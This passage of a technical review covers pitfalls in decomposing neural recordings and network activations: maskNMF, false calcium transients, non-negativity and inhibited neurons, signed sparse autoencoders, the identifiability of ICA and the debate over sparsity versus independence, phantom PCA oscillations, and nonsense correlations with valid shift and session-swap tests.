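Pasarkar and colleagues designed maskNMF to recover the solo frames. It first removes noise from the movie, then reverses the calcium decay in each pixel by computing sₜ = cₜ − g·cₜ₋₁, where cₜ is the pixel's brightness in frame t. Suppose that g is 0.9, one cell fires in frame 1 and an overlapping cell fires in frame 3. In the original movie, the first cell still has 81% of its brightness in frame 3. In the processed movie it has none, so the second cell appears alone. A neural network trained to recognise the shapes of neurons finds these isolated cells, and their shapes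 become the starting point for constrained NMF on the full movie. The starting point matters because NMF algorithms can reach different solutions from different starting points.

To test this, Pasarkar and colleagues simulated more than 200 movies over a wide range of densities. They compared maskNMF with Suite2p, the older constrained method localNMF, and an "oracle" that received the correct footprints and estimated only the time courses. They scored each method by the average similarity between true and recovered time courses, scoring missed neurons as zero, and counted unmatched components separately.

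Every method got worse as density rose. One of the test movies averaged 2.4 cells per pixel, compared with about 0.7 in the study's real Bessel movie. maskNMF clearly beat localNMF and Suite2p on both measures, and at many densities it came close to the oracle. Most of its errors on these simulations therefore probably came from the difficulty of separating overlapping time courses rather than from bad footprints.

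However, the simulation made the task easier in two ways. The movies followed the formula Y = AC + E, with no background term B. In real cortex, the neuropil, the tangle of dendrites and axons between cell bodies, takes up about 84% of the volume, according to the anatomical data that Song and colleagues used, and much of it glows. The same procedure also generated the test movies and the network's training data, so maskNMF had been trained on the kinds of shapes in the test, and its competitors had not. On real movies, Pasarkar and colleagues could only inspect the components and check that little visible signal remained after subtracting them. The comparison is good evidence that removing the calcium decay helps with overlapping cells, but we can learn little from it about how maskNMF would rank in tissue with a strong, changing background.

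### False flashes from neighbouring cells

Background matters because any light that a method fails to model has to go somewhere. Suppose a cell covers 100 pixels evenly and is silent. A dendrite that the program has not detected crosses 20 of those pixels and brightens by 5 units. Least squares estimates the cell's brightness as the average over its footprint:

(20 × 5 + 80 × 0) / 100 = 1

The output now contains a flash of size 1 that the cell never produced. If the program had included the dendrite as another component with the right footprint, it would have estimated zero for the cell.

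Gauthier, Koay and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging*, found that popular programs assign 10% to 20% of flashes to the wrong cell. They identify suspect flashes by comparing the picture of each flash with the cell's footprint. In the example above, only a fifth of the footprint would be lit. Their correction fits a set of small blobs of light alongside the footprint, so that light with the wrong shape can be assigned to the blobs instead of the cell.

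Gauthier and colleagues applied the correction to recordings from the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire when an animal is at a particular location, the cell's place field. The correction reduced the number of place cells by 15%, and 19% of the place fields moved by more than 10 centimetres. Left uncorrected, the errors would have changed a scientific result. This evidence is weaker than a paired recording because people classified the flashes as true or false by eye.

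Another group independently reached a similar view. *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus* reports that averaging the light over each cell gave a substantial rate of false flashes in densely labelled tissue. Its remedy also depends on shape, because a real flash forms a characteristic ring pattern within the cell.

*Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* (Keeley, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of false flashes on later analysis to that of a spike-sorting unit that contains several neurons. The same arithmetic applies to a network layer. If a dictionary lacks one of the network's features, a least-squares fit will assign that feature's activity to any learned directions that overlap with it, so those directions will seem to respond to unrelated things.

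### Inhibited neurons

Leakage adds false activity. The assumption that activity is never negative can also cause errors, by hiding real signals from neurons that fire steadily even at rest and signal by pausing. Steady firing keeps such a cell's glow at a high baseline, so a pause appears as a dip.

Suppose a cell's brightness falls from 10 units to 4 during a stimulus and then returns to 10. NMF could in principle describe the raw movie, because it contains only positive numbers. But analysts usually subtract the baseline before they look for patterns across neurons, which turns the dip into −6. The closest a non-negative component can get to −6 is zero, so the dip looks like no change.

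A common way of normalising brightness, (F − F₀)/F₀, makes the problem worse. Here F is the current brightness and F₀ is a baseline estimated from recent frames. If the baseline has fallen to 4 by the time the cell recovers to a brightness of 10, the formula gives (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5, a rise of 150%. The cell has only resumed its normal firing, but it appears to respond strongly just after the stimulus.

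Vanwalleghem, Constantin and Scott (2021), in *Calcium Imaging and the Curse of Negativity*, found both problems in recordings from larval zebrafish whose sense of balance they had stimulated. The false responses after a pause were as tall as real ones. K-means clustering, which allows negative values, found a group of inhibited neurons. NMF with 15 components missed this group in the same data but recovered the other groups with correlations above 0.9.

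They then used NAOMi to make ten movies of about 90 neurons each, in which 10% or 20% of the neurons fired steadily with random pauses. CellSort, which uses PCA and ICA, recovered 86% of these inhibited neurons, and Suite2p recovered 82%. CaImAn, which uses constrained NMF, recovered only 34%. Non-negativity probably doesn't fully explain this gap, because CaImAn also recovered the smallest share of activated neurons, 38% compared with 58% for CellSort and 54% for Suite2p.

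The ranking also differs from that of Song and colleagues, who found PCA combined with ICA the weakest of the three methods at finding cells. Vanwalleghem and colleagues suggest that simulating a protein that glows only in the cell nucleus, as they did, may favour CellSort. A ranking from one kind of simulated tissue may therefore not hold for another.

Many laboratories then estimate the spikes behind each time course. Vanwalleghem and colleagues gave five programs the ideal time courses, to rule out demixing errors, and measured the correlation between estimated and true spikes.

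| Program | Activated neurons | Inhibited neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Suite2p | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| CaImAn | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| MLspike | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CellSort | 0.08 | 0.00 |

CASCADE, a trained neural network, performed best on activated neurons but was nearly useless on inhibited ones. A benchmark of only activated neurons would have ranked it first. CaImAn did best on inhibited neurons despite its non-negative model, but it still produced false spikes as the glow returned to baseline. The methods had less trouble with neurons that were sometimes activated and sometimes inhibited.

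Vanwalleghem and colleagues recommend looking for dips with k-means or PCA before using any method that assumes they don't exist. *Localized semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (LocaNMF) of widefield calcium imaging data* (Saxena, Kinsella and colleagues, 2020) instead relaxes that assumption, using a factorisation that requires only one of the two matrices to be nonnegative.

### Opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders

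A standard SAE also restricts only one matrix. The strengths in its code cannot be negative, but its directions can contain negative numbers. It can therefore represent a dip, but only by learning a second direction that points the opposite way. NMF applied to game-playing agents allows no negative numbers in either matrix.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the three common types of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) cannot give a feature a negative activation. Suppose a language model represents "man" as 2d and "woman" as −2d, where d is some direction in a layer. An SAE that has learned only d can describe "man" but not "woman", so it has to learn −d as a second feature. This proves that a two-sided concept needs a pair of features, but not how many concepts in a real model are two-sided.

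Zhu and colleagues fix this problem by letting features take negative values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values its encoder produces and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k values furthest from zero in either direction. If the encoder produces (3, −5, 1, 0.5) and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. One feature can then be positive for "man" and negative for "woman", and they show an example of a feature that does this.

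They trained the three types on four language models, with AbsTopK in place of ReLU. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error. It was also slightly better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its features. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with TopK features raised the score on a safety test from 17.0 to 78.2, and AbsTopK raised it to 81.3 with a slightly smaller loss of general knowledge.

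*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives another reason to care about opposite pairs. The classical theorems on when a sparse code is unique allow negative strengths and require that no two directions be too similar, ignoring sign. A dictionary that contains both d and −d violates this requirement because the two are identical when sign is ignored.

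Nelson and colleagues retested AbsTopK with their own training procedure. On artificial activations, AbsTopK cut the reconstruction error by 15% to 29% and made the dictionaries much more repeatable. On real activations, it raised the error by about 7% in the language model Pythia-160M and 8% in the image model DINOv2, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues had found. Dictionaries from separate training runs still agreed more closely, with the average similarity of matched directions rising from 0.81 to 0.87 in Pythia and from 0.84 to 0.86 in DINOv2. But AbsTopK scored lower than TopK on a test of removing unwanted associations from a classifier, 0.33 against 0.38. Nelson and colleagues point out that this test sets features to zero, which may favour codes in which zero means "absent".

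Signed codes can also merge unrelated features. In the smallest example of superposition, a single unit held the value f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ were unrelated features that rarely occurred together. A positive code would correctly describe that unit with two opposite directions, one for each feature, while a signed code would combine them into one feature with two unrelated meanings. An opposite pair can therefore be a false split of one concept or a correct separation of two. To tell which, researchers can look at which inputs activate each direction, then intervene to see whether the two directions have opposite or unrelated effects on the rest of the network.

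## ICA of brain scans: repeatable components, disputed meaning

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active tissue. The scanner records this signal in thousands of small blocks, called voxels, about every second. A pipette recording can confirm a unit found by a spike sorter, but a brain network spans many regions, and no second instrument can record it in isolation. Researchers have therefore relied on a theorem about when ICA gives the right answer, and on tests of whether the same components reappear.

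Researchers usually apply spatial ICA, which looks for independent maps rather than independent time courses, because it treats each voxel as a sample and voxels far outnumber time points. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* describes ICA as widely applied to fMRI, but sensitive to noise and prone to getting stuck in poor solutions.

### The ICA theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*, gave ICA its formal definition and proved when it has only one answer. Suppose x = As, where A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. If the outputs y = Bx are independent of each other, then

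BA = PD

where P is a permutation matrix and D is an invertible diagonal matrix. In other words, the outputs are the true sources, up to order and scale (including sign).

According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. The outputs are independent weighted sums of the sources, so a non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. If one source is Gaussian, it can't appear in two outputs either, because it would be the only source they shared and would make them correlated. Each source therefore appears in exactly one output, and since BA is invertible, each output contains exactly one source.

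Two Gaussian sources break this argument. If both have variance 1, their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂, with mean 0 and variance 1 depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. Rotating by 45° gives y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so no amount of data can show which pair is the true one. If each source is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same rotation produces the points (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). These outputs are uncorrelated but not independent, so ICA can reject this rotation.

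Comon's theorem assumes unlimited data, no noise, independent sources and at least as many recordings as sources. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the familiar rule of "at most one Gaussian" source applies only when there are at least as many recordings as sources, and they derive the exact condition for identifiability when there are fewer. A network layer in superposition has more features than units, so the theorem does not cover it.

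### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing can be nonlinear, an algorithm that finds independent outputs has not necessarily found the sources. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with a percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. We could instead keep weight and replace height with a percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs are independent and contain all the original information. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this construction works for practically any data.

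Hyvärinen and others later restored uniqueness by adding information. This can be time structure, such as each source's tendency to resemble its own recent past, or an auxiliary variable, such as a label or the time of recording, that changes each source's distribution in a known context. Zhou and Klindt (2026) note in *Complete or Sparse* that many such theorems recover the sources only up to a linear mixture, while some based on time structure recover them up to order.

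Zhou and Klindt extend this to trained classifiers. They assume that the true log-odds of the labels are linear in some hidden variables. They prove that, at the training optimum, the part of a layer used for classification is a linear mixture of those variables if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In their simulation, where the labels depended on eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones with two, four or six units, and both were nearly perfect with eight or ten. This gives some support for linear demixing of network layers, but the theorem concerns classifiers rather than policies, and separating the mixture still requires a further assumption such as sparsity.

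### ICASSO

Most ICA algorithms start from a random guess and improve it step by step, so they can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. A component may also reflect a quirk of the particular sample. In a 2013 review, Hyvärinen treats the first risk as a matter of computational reliability and the second as a matter of statistical reliability. He complains that researchers often report components without any validation.

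Johan Himberg, Hyvärinen and Fabrizio Esposito addressed both in ICASSO, a program they published in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Run ICA many times, from new random starting points, on resampled versions of the data, or both.
2. Pool the components from all runs and calculate the absolute correlation between every pair. The absolute value is needed because the sign of a component is arbitrary.
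3. Group similar components into clusters. This also solves the problem that the order of components changes from run to run.
4. Score each cluster by its average similarity inside the cluster minus its average similarity to components outside it.
5. Report the most central member of each cluster.

Suppose 20 runs produce a cluster whose members have an average correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.10 with everything else. Its score is the difference, 0.85. A looser cluster, with averages of 0.60 and 0.25, scores 0.35, and an analyst would distrust it.

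*Electroconvulsive Therapy Response in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a typical use. Researchers extracted 75 components and ran the algorithm 20 times with ICASSO. Three raters then inspected the maps and frequency spectra to choose which components to study. ICASSO cannot make that choice, because a scanner fault can be as repeatable as a brain network. For *Brains and phantoms*, Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues (2006) scanned a uniform sphere, which has no physiology. ICA still found artifacts from the equipment or its surroundings that could easily be mistaken for physiological signals.

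### Replication in split data and across subjects

Finding a component again in a second dataset is a harder test than finding it again by rerunning ICA on the same data. Researchers can divide one recording into halves, or analyse each subject separately, and then look for components that match. Some matches will occur by chance, so *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2011) proposes formal tests for consistency across datasets.

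The null model in Hyvärinen's version follows from how ICA works. Most algorithms first "whiten" the data, making them uncorrelated with variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to find. If ICA had found no real structure, that rotation would be random. The test therefore calculates how similar the components of two datasets would be under random rotations and gives each observed match a p-value. With 75 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.12, but the best of 75 candidate matches would average about 0.3, so a match of 0.3 is not evidence that a component is repeatable.

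This test works only if each subject is analysed separately. Many fMRI studies instead join the data from all subjects, run ICA once, and use the group result to reconstruct a map for each person. Those maps resemble each other partly because they come from the same group solution.

### The number of components

Analysts usually reduce the data with PCA before running ICA, and the number of dimensions they keep affects what counts as one network. Suppose two equally large regions have time courses with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. PCA describes them with a shared direction of variance 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a difference of variance 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the shared direction holds 95% of the variance. ICA returns one map containing both regions if the analyst keeps only the shared direction, but it can return two maps if the analyst also keeps the difference. Analyses with about 20 components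 tend to return large networks, and analyses with 70 or more tend to return parts of those networks.

Neither answer is necessarily wrong, and the theorem can't decide between them because it takes the number of sources as given. In a 2001 textbook with Juha Karhunen, Hyvärinen and Oja mention keeping enough dimensions to explain, for example, 90% of the variance, a threshold that would merge the two regions above. They add that researchers often choose the number by trial and error. The electroconvulsive therapy study used 75 components, partly because that number gives components that correspond to known networks. That is reasonable for studying those networks, but it means the match is not independent evidence for them.

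Other studies use a statistical criterion to choose the number of components. *Mapping Brain Response to Pain in Fibromyalgia Patients Using Temporal Analysis* used minimum description length, which balances goodness of fit against model complexity, and estimated the number separately for each group of subjects. If the numbers differ, ICA could split a network in one group but not in the other, and this could look like a difference between the groups' brains.

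Components can also stay merged for other reasons. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) reanalysed scans of people looking at eight categories of pictures, including faces, houses and shoes. ICA consistently returned one component that tracked when any picture was on screen, but it did not separate the categories. Keeping more PCA dimensions did not change the contrast of the components.

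They then joined each category's blocks into one recording for the odd-numbered runs and another for the even-numbered runs. Using maps from one half, they could now identify the category in the other half with 89% accuracy for Infomax and 82% for FastICA, the two most common ICA algorithms for fMRI. A conventional analysis had reached 96%. So the scans contained repeatable information about each category, but ICA recovered it only after the researchers had sorted the data by category label.

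### Spikes and bumps from too little data

With too few samples, ICA can produce sources that do not exist. In the extreme case, with as many mixtures as time points, the data matrix X is square and usually invertible, so the unmixing matrix B = SX⁻¹ can produce any set of sources S. An algorithm that searches for heavy-tailed sources will then return the most heavy-tailed signal possible, which is zero except at one moment.

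For a signal of T points with variance 1, that spike has a height of about √T and a kurtosis of about T − 3, or 497 for 500 points. Real heavy-tailed signals often have a kurtosis in the single digits, far below the spike's.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja illustrate this with three heavy-tailed signals of 500 points each, which they mixed into 500 recordings with a little noise. When they kept three PCA dimensions, two ICA algorithms recovered all three signals. With 50 dimensions the signals were still visible but noisier, and with 400 the output contained only spikes. They then smoothed the recordings with a ten-point moving average and kept 50 dimensions again. The algorithms recovered none of the signals and produced isolated bumps instead. Smoothing makes neighbouring points nearly identical, so 500 smoothed points hold only as much information as far fewer unsmoothed ones.

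Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, found two artifacts, spikes and bumps, in both artificial signals and magnetic recordings of the brain. They attribute the spikes to too few samples or too much noise. The bumps are harder to avoid because they appear in data dominated by slow fluctuations, and Särelä and Vigário argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve that problem.

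Rerunning the algorithm may not reveal these artifacts, because in the extreme case the best solution is always the same set of spikes, one per time point. The footprint of each spike is a copy of the recording at that moment, so a second recording would give different footprints. Spatial ICA of brain scans is less prone to these artifacts because it has thousands of voxels to use as samples, although neighbouring voxels resemble each other. Consecutive steps of a game agent's rollout are often similar too, so 10,000 steps may provide far fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

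### Independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues accepted that ICA often works on brain scans but doubted that independence is the reason. Nothing in the physics makes two brain maps independent across voxels. If each map is simply on or off in each voxel, independence requires an exact amount of overlap:

(voxels in both) / (voxels in map 1) = (voxels in map 2) / (all voxels)

They tested this on an artificial "brain" of 100 × 100 pixels with two sources. Each source had a rectangular active region with high values and a background with low values. The regions covered 1,500 and 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, so the sources were independent if they shared exactly 300. With that overlap, Infomax and FastICA both failed, leaving a ghost of each box in the other's map. When Daubechies and colleagues moved the boxes apart, which made the sources dependent, both algorithms succeeded. A more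 flexible ICA algorithm, which learned the distribution of each source, did the opposite. (The failure depended on the details. When the values inside the active regions varied more, both standard algorithms also separated the independent boxes.)

The size of the boxes mattered more than their overlap. When the boxes covered 4% and 5% of the pixels, both algorithms worked at every overlap tested. When they covered about half, FastICA did best with independent sources, and Infomax succeeded only when the boxes barely overlapped. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that these algorithms succeed by finding sparse sources, which are maps with few active voxels.

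Three people were then scanned while they watched two flashing wedges on a disc. Each wedge covered 120°, a third of the disc, so the two were independent within the disc when they overlapped by 40°, a third of a wedge. Scans with each wedge shown alone provided something close to ground truth. ICA was little or no more accurate when the wedges were independent. Its accuracy mostly rose when the analysis included more of the brain outside the area that responded to the disc. Adding those voxels made the maps sparser and destroyed their independence.

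Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues reject this conclusion in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013). They argue that Daubechies and colleagues misidentified the sources. The algorithms' settings suited the values inside the active region, but an ICA source is the whole map, including the background. In the medium and large boxes, the active and background values form two separate peaks, and the kurtosis of the whole map is close to zero, as it is for a Gaussian. Standard Infomax assumes one peak with heavy tails, and this version of FastICA relies on kurtosis, so both should fail on such sources even if the sources are perfectly independent.

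In the original simulations, changing the box size also changed the shape of the distribution, so the effects of shape and sparsity could not be separated. Calhoun and colleagues therefore kept the sources independent throughout, drew them from the same distributions, and used 100 random mixing matrices. They also added a flexible algorithm called ICA-EBM and a case in which the active region filled nearly the whole grid. The last three columns of the table show the separation error, where zero is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good.

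| Active region | Kurtosis of the two sources | Standard Infomax | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The standard algorithms did best on the very large regions, which were the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used. ICA-EBM did well in every case. A version of Infomax designed for light-tailed sources also separated the large regions, with an error of 0.03, but failed on the small and very large ones.

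The two groups also disagreed about an example in which ICA seemed to separate sparse Gaussian sources, which the theorem rules out. Daubechies and colleagues drew each source's values from a wide Gaussian at some times and from one a tenth as wide at the others. Calhoun and colleagues point out that such a mixture is not Gaussian (they measured kurtosis values of 3.1 and 3.5), so ICA should be able to separate these sources, as it did.

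Calhoun and colleagues explain the simulations better. Their case against sparsity is weaker, because it depends on which value counts as zero. If nearly every pixel is active and the analyst subtracts the mean, as is standard for fMRI, the active pixels lie near zero and the few background pixels lie far from it. Many people would call that sparse, and Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of sparsity is ambiguous.

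They did not reanalyse the wedge experiment, but their explanation could also apply to it. Adding inactive voxels to a map gives its distribution heavier tails, which the standard algorithms need. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sparsity matters separately from the shape of the distribution, though it does show that ICA can recover brain maps that are not independent. In a review, Hyvärinen agrees that ICA often works well on sources that are far from independent, and therefore sees little use in testing whether the components are independent.

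### Repeatable features with the wrong explanation

Likewise, a feature in an artificial network can pass every replication test even if the method's assumptions about it are wrong. Suppose a game agent has a feature that responds to coins, which are visible on 3% of steps. The feature's strengths will have heavy tails because coins are rare. ICA could find it on every run even if coins usually appear next to hazards, which would make the coin and hazard features far from independent. An SAE could also find it, whether or not the layer is in superposition.

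This also weakens the evidence from agreement between ICA and SAEs, such as the similar directions that *ICA Lens* found in language models. A common form of ICA maximises a smoothed version of −|y| for each output y, subject to whitening. That is close to minimising the sum of absolute strengths, the penalty in a standard SAE. Both methods therefore favour heavy-tailed directions and could make the same mistake. Researchers can find out which property a method relies on as Calhoun and colleagues did with the boxes, by creating artificial data with known sources and varying the shape of the sources' distributions while keeping the sources independent.

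## Smooth recordings that produce false patterns

Brain signals and game scenes mostly change gradually, so each sample in a recording resembles the one before it. PCA can turn such data into a series of waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. Ordinary significance tests also fail on slow signals, because they find strong relationships between unrelated signals.

### PCA of a random walk

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step:

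xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA returns when the walk has far more dimensions than steps. In so many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. If each has length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared distance between any two positions:

‖xₜ − xₛ‖² ≈ |t − s|

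The distances between data points don't depend on the directions of the steps. The time courses that PCA returns depend only on these distances, so every such walk of the same length gives the same time courses.

A two-step walk through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) is enough to show the pattern. The first principal component is the diagonal, and the positions along it, measured from their average, rise steadily from −0.71 to 0 to 0.71. Along the second component, they rise from −0.24 to 0.47 and then fall back to −0.24. The first component holds 75% of the variance. Any other two perpendicular steps of length 1 would give the same numbers, up to sign.

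With n positions, the time course of component k is close to a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the recording. Its variance is proportional to:

λₖ = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

These values add up to (n² − 1)/6, so for a long walk the share of component k is:

(n² / (π²k²)) / (n²/6) = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach the same formula less directly, by adding up the variance without first subtracting the average position, which would give the first component only 20%, and then rescaling the shares to sum to one. The formula is correct, but it gives the first two components 76%, not the roughly 80% stated in the paper. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predictions.

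A plot of the second component against the first is a smooth arc, which could easily be misread as one process that develops steadily and another that peaks halfway. *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that the arc can appear without an extreme number of dimensions. A walk in five dimensions still looks random, but one with 250 points in 25 dimensions already looks suspiciously orderly.

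Most real signals do not wander off without limit, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks that are pulled back towards a centre by a fraction α of the distance at each step. The influence of past steps then fades over about 1/α steps. Over 1,000 steps, a walk with α = 0.0001 was almost identical to one with no pull. The difference became visible at α = 0.001, and at α = 0.1 the curves were unrecognisable. The false waves are thus most prominent when a recording is short compared with the time over which the influence of the signal's past fades.

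### Phantom oscillations

Maxwell Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) and identified two causes, both common in neuroscience. The data may be smooth in time or space, or a signal may occur slightly earlier in some observations than in others. Ordinary cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, does not detect the problem because the held-out data are smooth too.

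Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, that PCA of photographs also produces waves, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a related result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position. Because so many kinds of data lead to similar components, the components are poor evidence about what produced the data.

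An example of shifted signals comes from recordings of a working-memory task, in which neurons carried information about the animal's decision. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports that the second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. It explains this with a simple model. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but the researchers recorded the neurons in different sessions, and the response began at slightly different times. Neuron i, with strength aᵢ and shift τᵢ, then has the response:

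aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The first term is the true signal, and the second adds its slope, which is positive and then negative. Larger shifts also add the second derivative, which has three lobes. If the standard deviation is 200 milliseconds for the bell curve and 100 for the shifts, the second component has about a tenth of the variance of the first. An analyst could mistake a single decision signal for several.

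### Correlations between unrelated slow signals

In a satirical 2021 study, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. His point, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains, was that two unrelated signals often rise or fall together if both change slowly, and that a test that treats every time point as independent will then give a significant result.

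Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how badly such tests fail. Each simulated session had 200 trials and ten neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. Harris then tried to predict two behavioural variables that had no connection to the neurons. One was a block variable, such as which of two choices was more likely to earn a reward, that switched every 50 to 70 trials. With so few switches, some neurons' firing rates changed at about the same times by chance. The other variable drifted continuously, as running speed might. The standard test for linear regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations of each kind.

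Cross-validation helped less than one might expect:

| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

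For the three kinds of cross-validation, a false positive means that the neurons improved predictions for held-out trials by any amount. This criterion is looser than the 5% significance level of the other two tests, but many researchers would accept such an improvement as evidence. Holding out random trials fails because almost every test trial has near-identical neighbours in the training data.

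Harris argues that the question of whether two time series are correlated is usually defined wrongly, and that they are correlated only if the relationship holds across repeats of the whole experiment, not just across the moments of one session.

### Tests that preserve slow changes

A valid test compares the real result with results from data that are just as smooth but lack the relationship being tested. Harris recommends the "pseudosession" method when the experimenter generated one of the variables at random. The analyst uses the same random rule to generate many new block sequences, tries to predict each one from the real neural recording, and counts how often the prediction is at least as good as for the real sequence. In Harris's simulations, the method gave correct p-values.

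The experimenter does not control running speed, so the analyst cannot generate new versions of it. With several sessions, the analyst can instead pair the neurons of one session with the behaviour of another. If the relationship is real, the true pairing should predict behaviour better than nearly all the others. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. This test also worked in the simulations, but it does not establish the cause of the relationship. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from session to session, the true pairing can predict behaviour best for that reason alone.

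With only one session, the analyst can shift one signal in time. In the simplest version, a circular shift, the analyst moves the neural recording later by, for example, 75 trials and puts the trials that fall off the end back at the beginning. But the end of a drifting recording rarely matches its start, so this creates a sudden jump. The jump makes the shifted data worse at predicting behaviour, so the real data seem to predict it unusually well, even if the two are unrelated. Harris found far more false positives with circular shifts than with linear ones, which avoid the jump by discarding data at the edges.

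In Harris's linear test, the analyst sets aside 19 trials at each end of the behavioural record and compares the central 162 with 39 stretches of the neural recording, shifted by −19 to +19 trials. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the unshifted stretch gives the best prediction. This test detected every real relationship with the block variable and 89% of those with the continuous variable. The test is guaranteed to be valid only if one of the signals is stationary, meaning its statistics do not depend on the time since the session began.

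Analysts also apply circular shifts to separate trials. MNE's *time shift dss*, part of the documentation of a software project for brain recordings, describes a check that shifts all channels of a trial together by a random amount. This preserves the relationships between channels but destroys any timing that the trials share. An analyst who tuned settings on the real data has to repeat the same search on every shifted copy, or the comparison will unfairly favor the real result.

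In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a more general control for recordings with many neurons, time points and experimental conditions. Their method measures the means and covariances across neurons, across time and across conditions, then generates surrogate data that match them but are otherwise as random as possible. If a pattern is equally strong in the surrogate data, those means and covariances are enough to explain it. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* applies this control to neurons that respond when a sound stops.

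Shuffling the time points of each variable would be a poor test of whether a pattern in smooth data is meaningful. A reader of *the purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data to break up its correlations and comparing the PCA variances before and after. For the random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, shuffling each dimension separately would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 61% to well under 1%. The test would correctly reject the idea that the time points are independent, but an analyst could easily mistake that for proof of a meaningful pattern.

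Neuroscientists needed several attempts to find an adequate control for a famous result, the apparent rotation of activity in the motor cortex during reaching. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts the dispute. The original researchers checked the rotations by shuffling responses between conditions. Others then found that a simpler model produced trivial rotations that this shuffle failed to expose, and they proposed a control that preserved the covariance between neurons. Elsayed and Cunningham's stricter control supported the claim that the pattern was more than a by-product of simpler properties. It was still unclear what the rotations meant, because neurons that peak one after another, as in a wave travelling across the cortex, also produce them.

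### The held-out test in seqNMF

Some methods look for sequences directly. Plain NMF ignores time order: shuffling the frames of a recording shuffles the time courses but leaves the footprints unchanged. Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, present seqNMF, which gives each footprint a duration. With n for the neuron, k for the component and ℓ for the delay within a sequence, the model is:

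Xₙₜ ≈ Σₖ Σ_ℓ Wₙₖ_ℓ Hₖ,ₜ₋_ℓ

W contains the sequences, and H contains the times at which they occur. All entries are non-negative. Without further constraints, the method often splits one sequence across several components, so seqNMF adds a penalty when two components explain the same activity.

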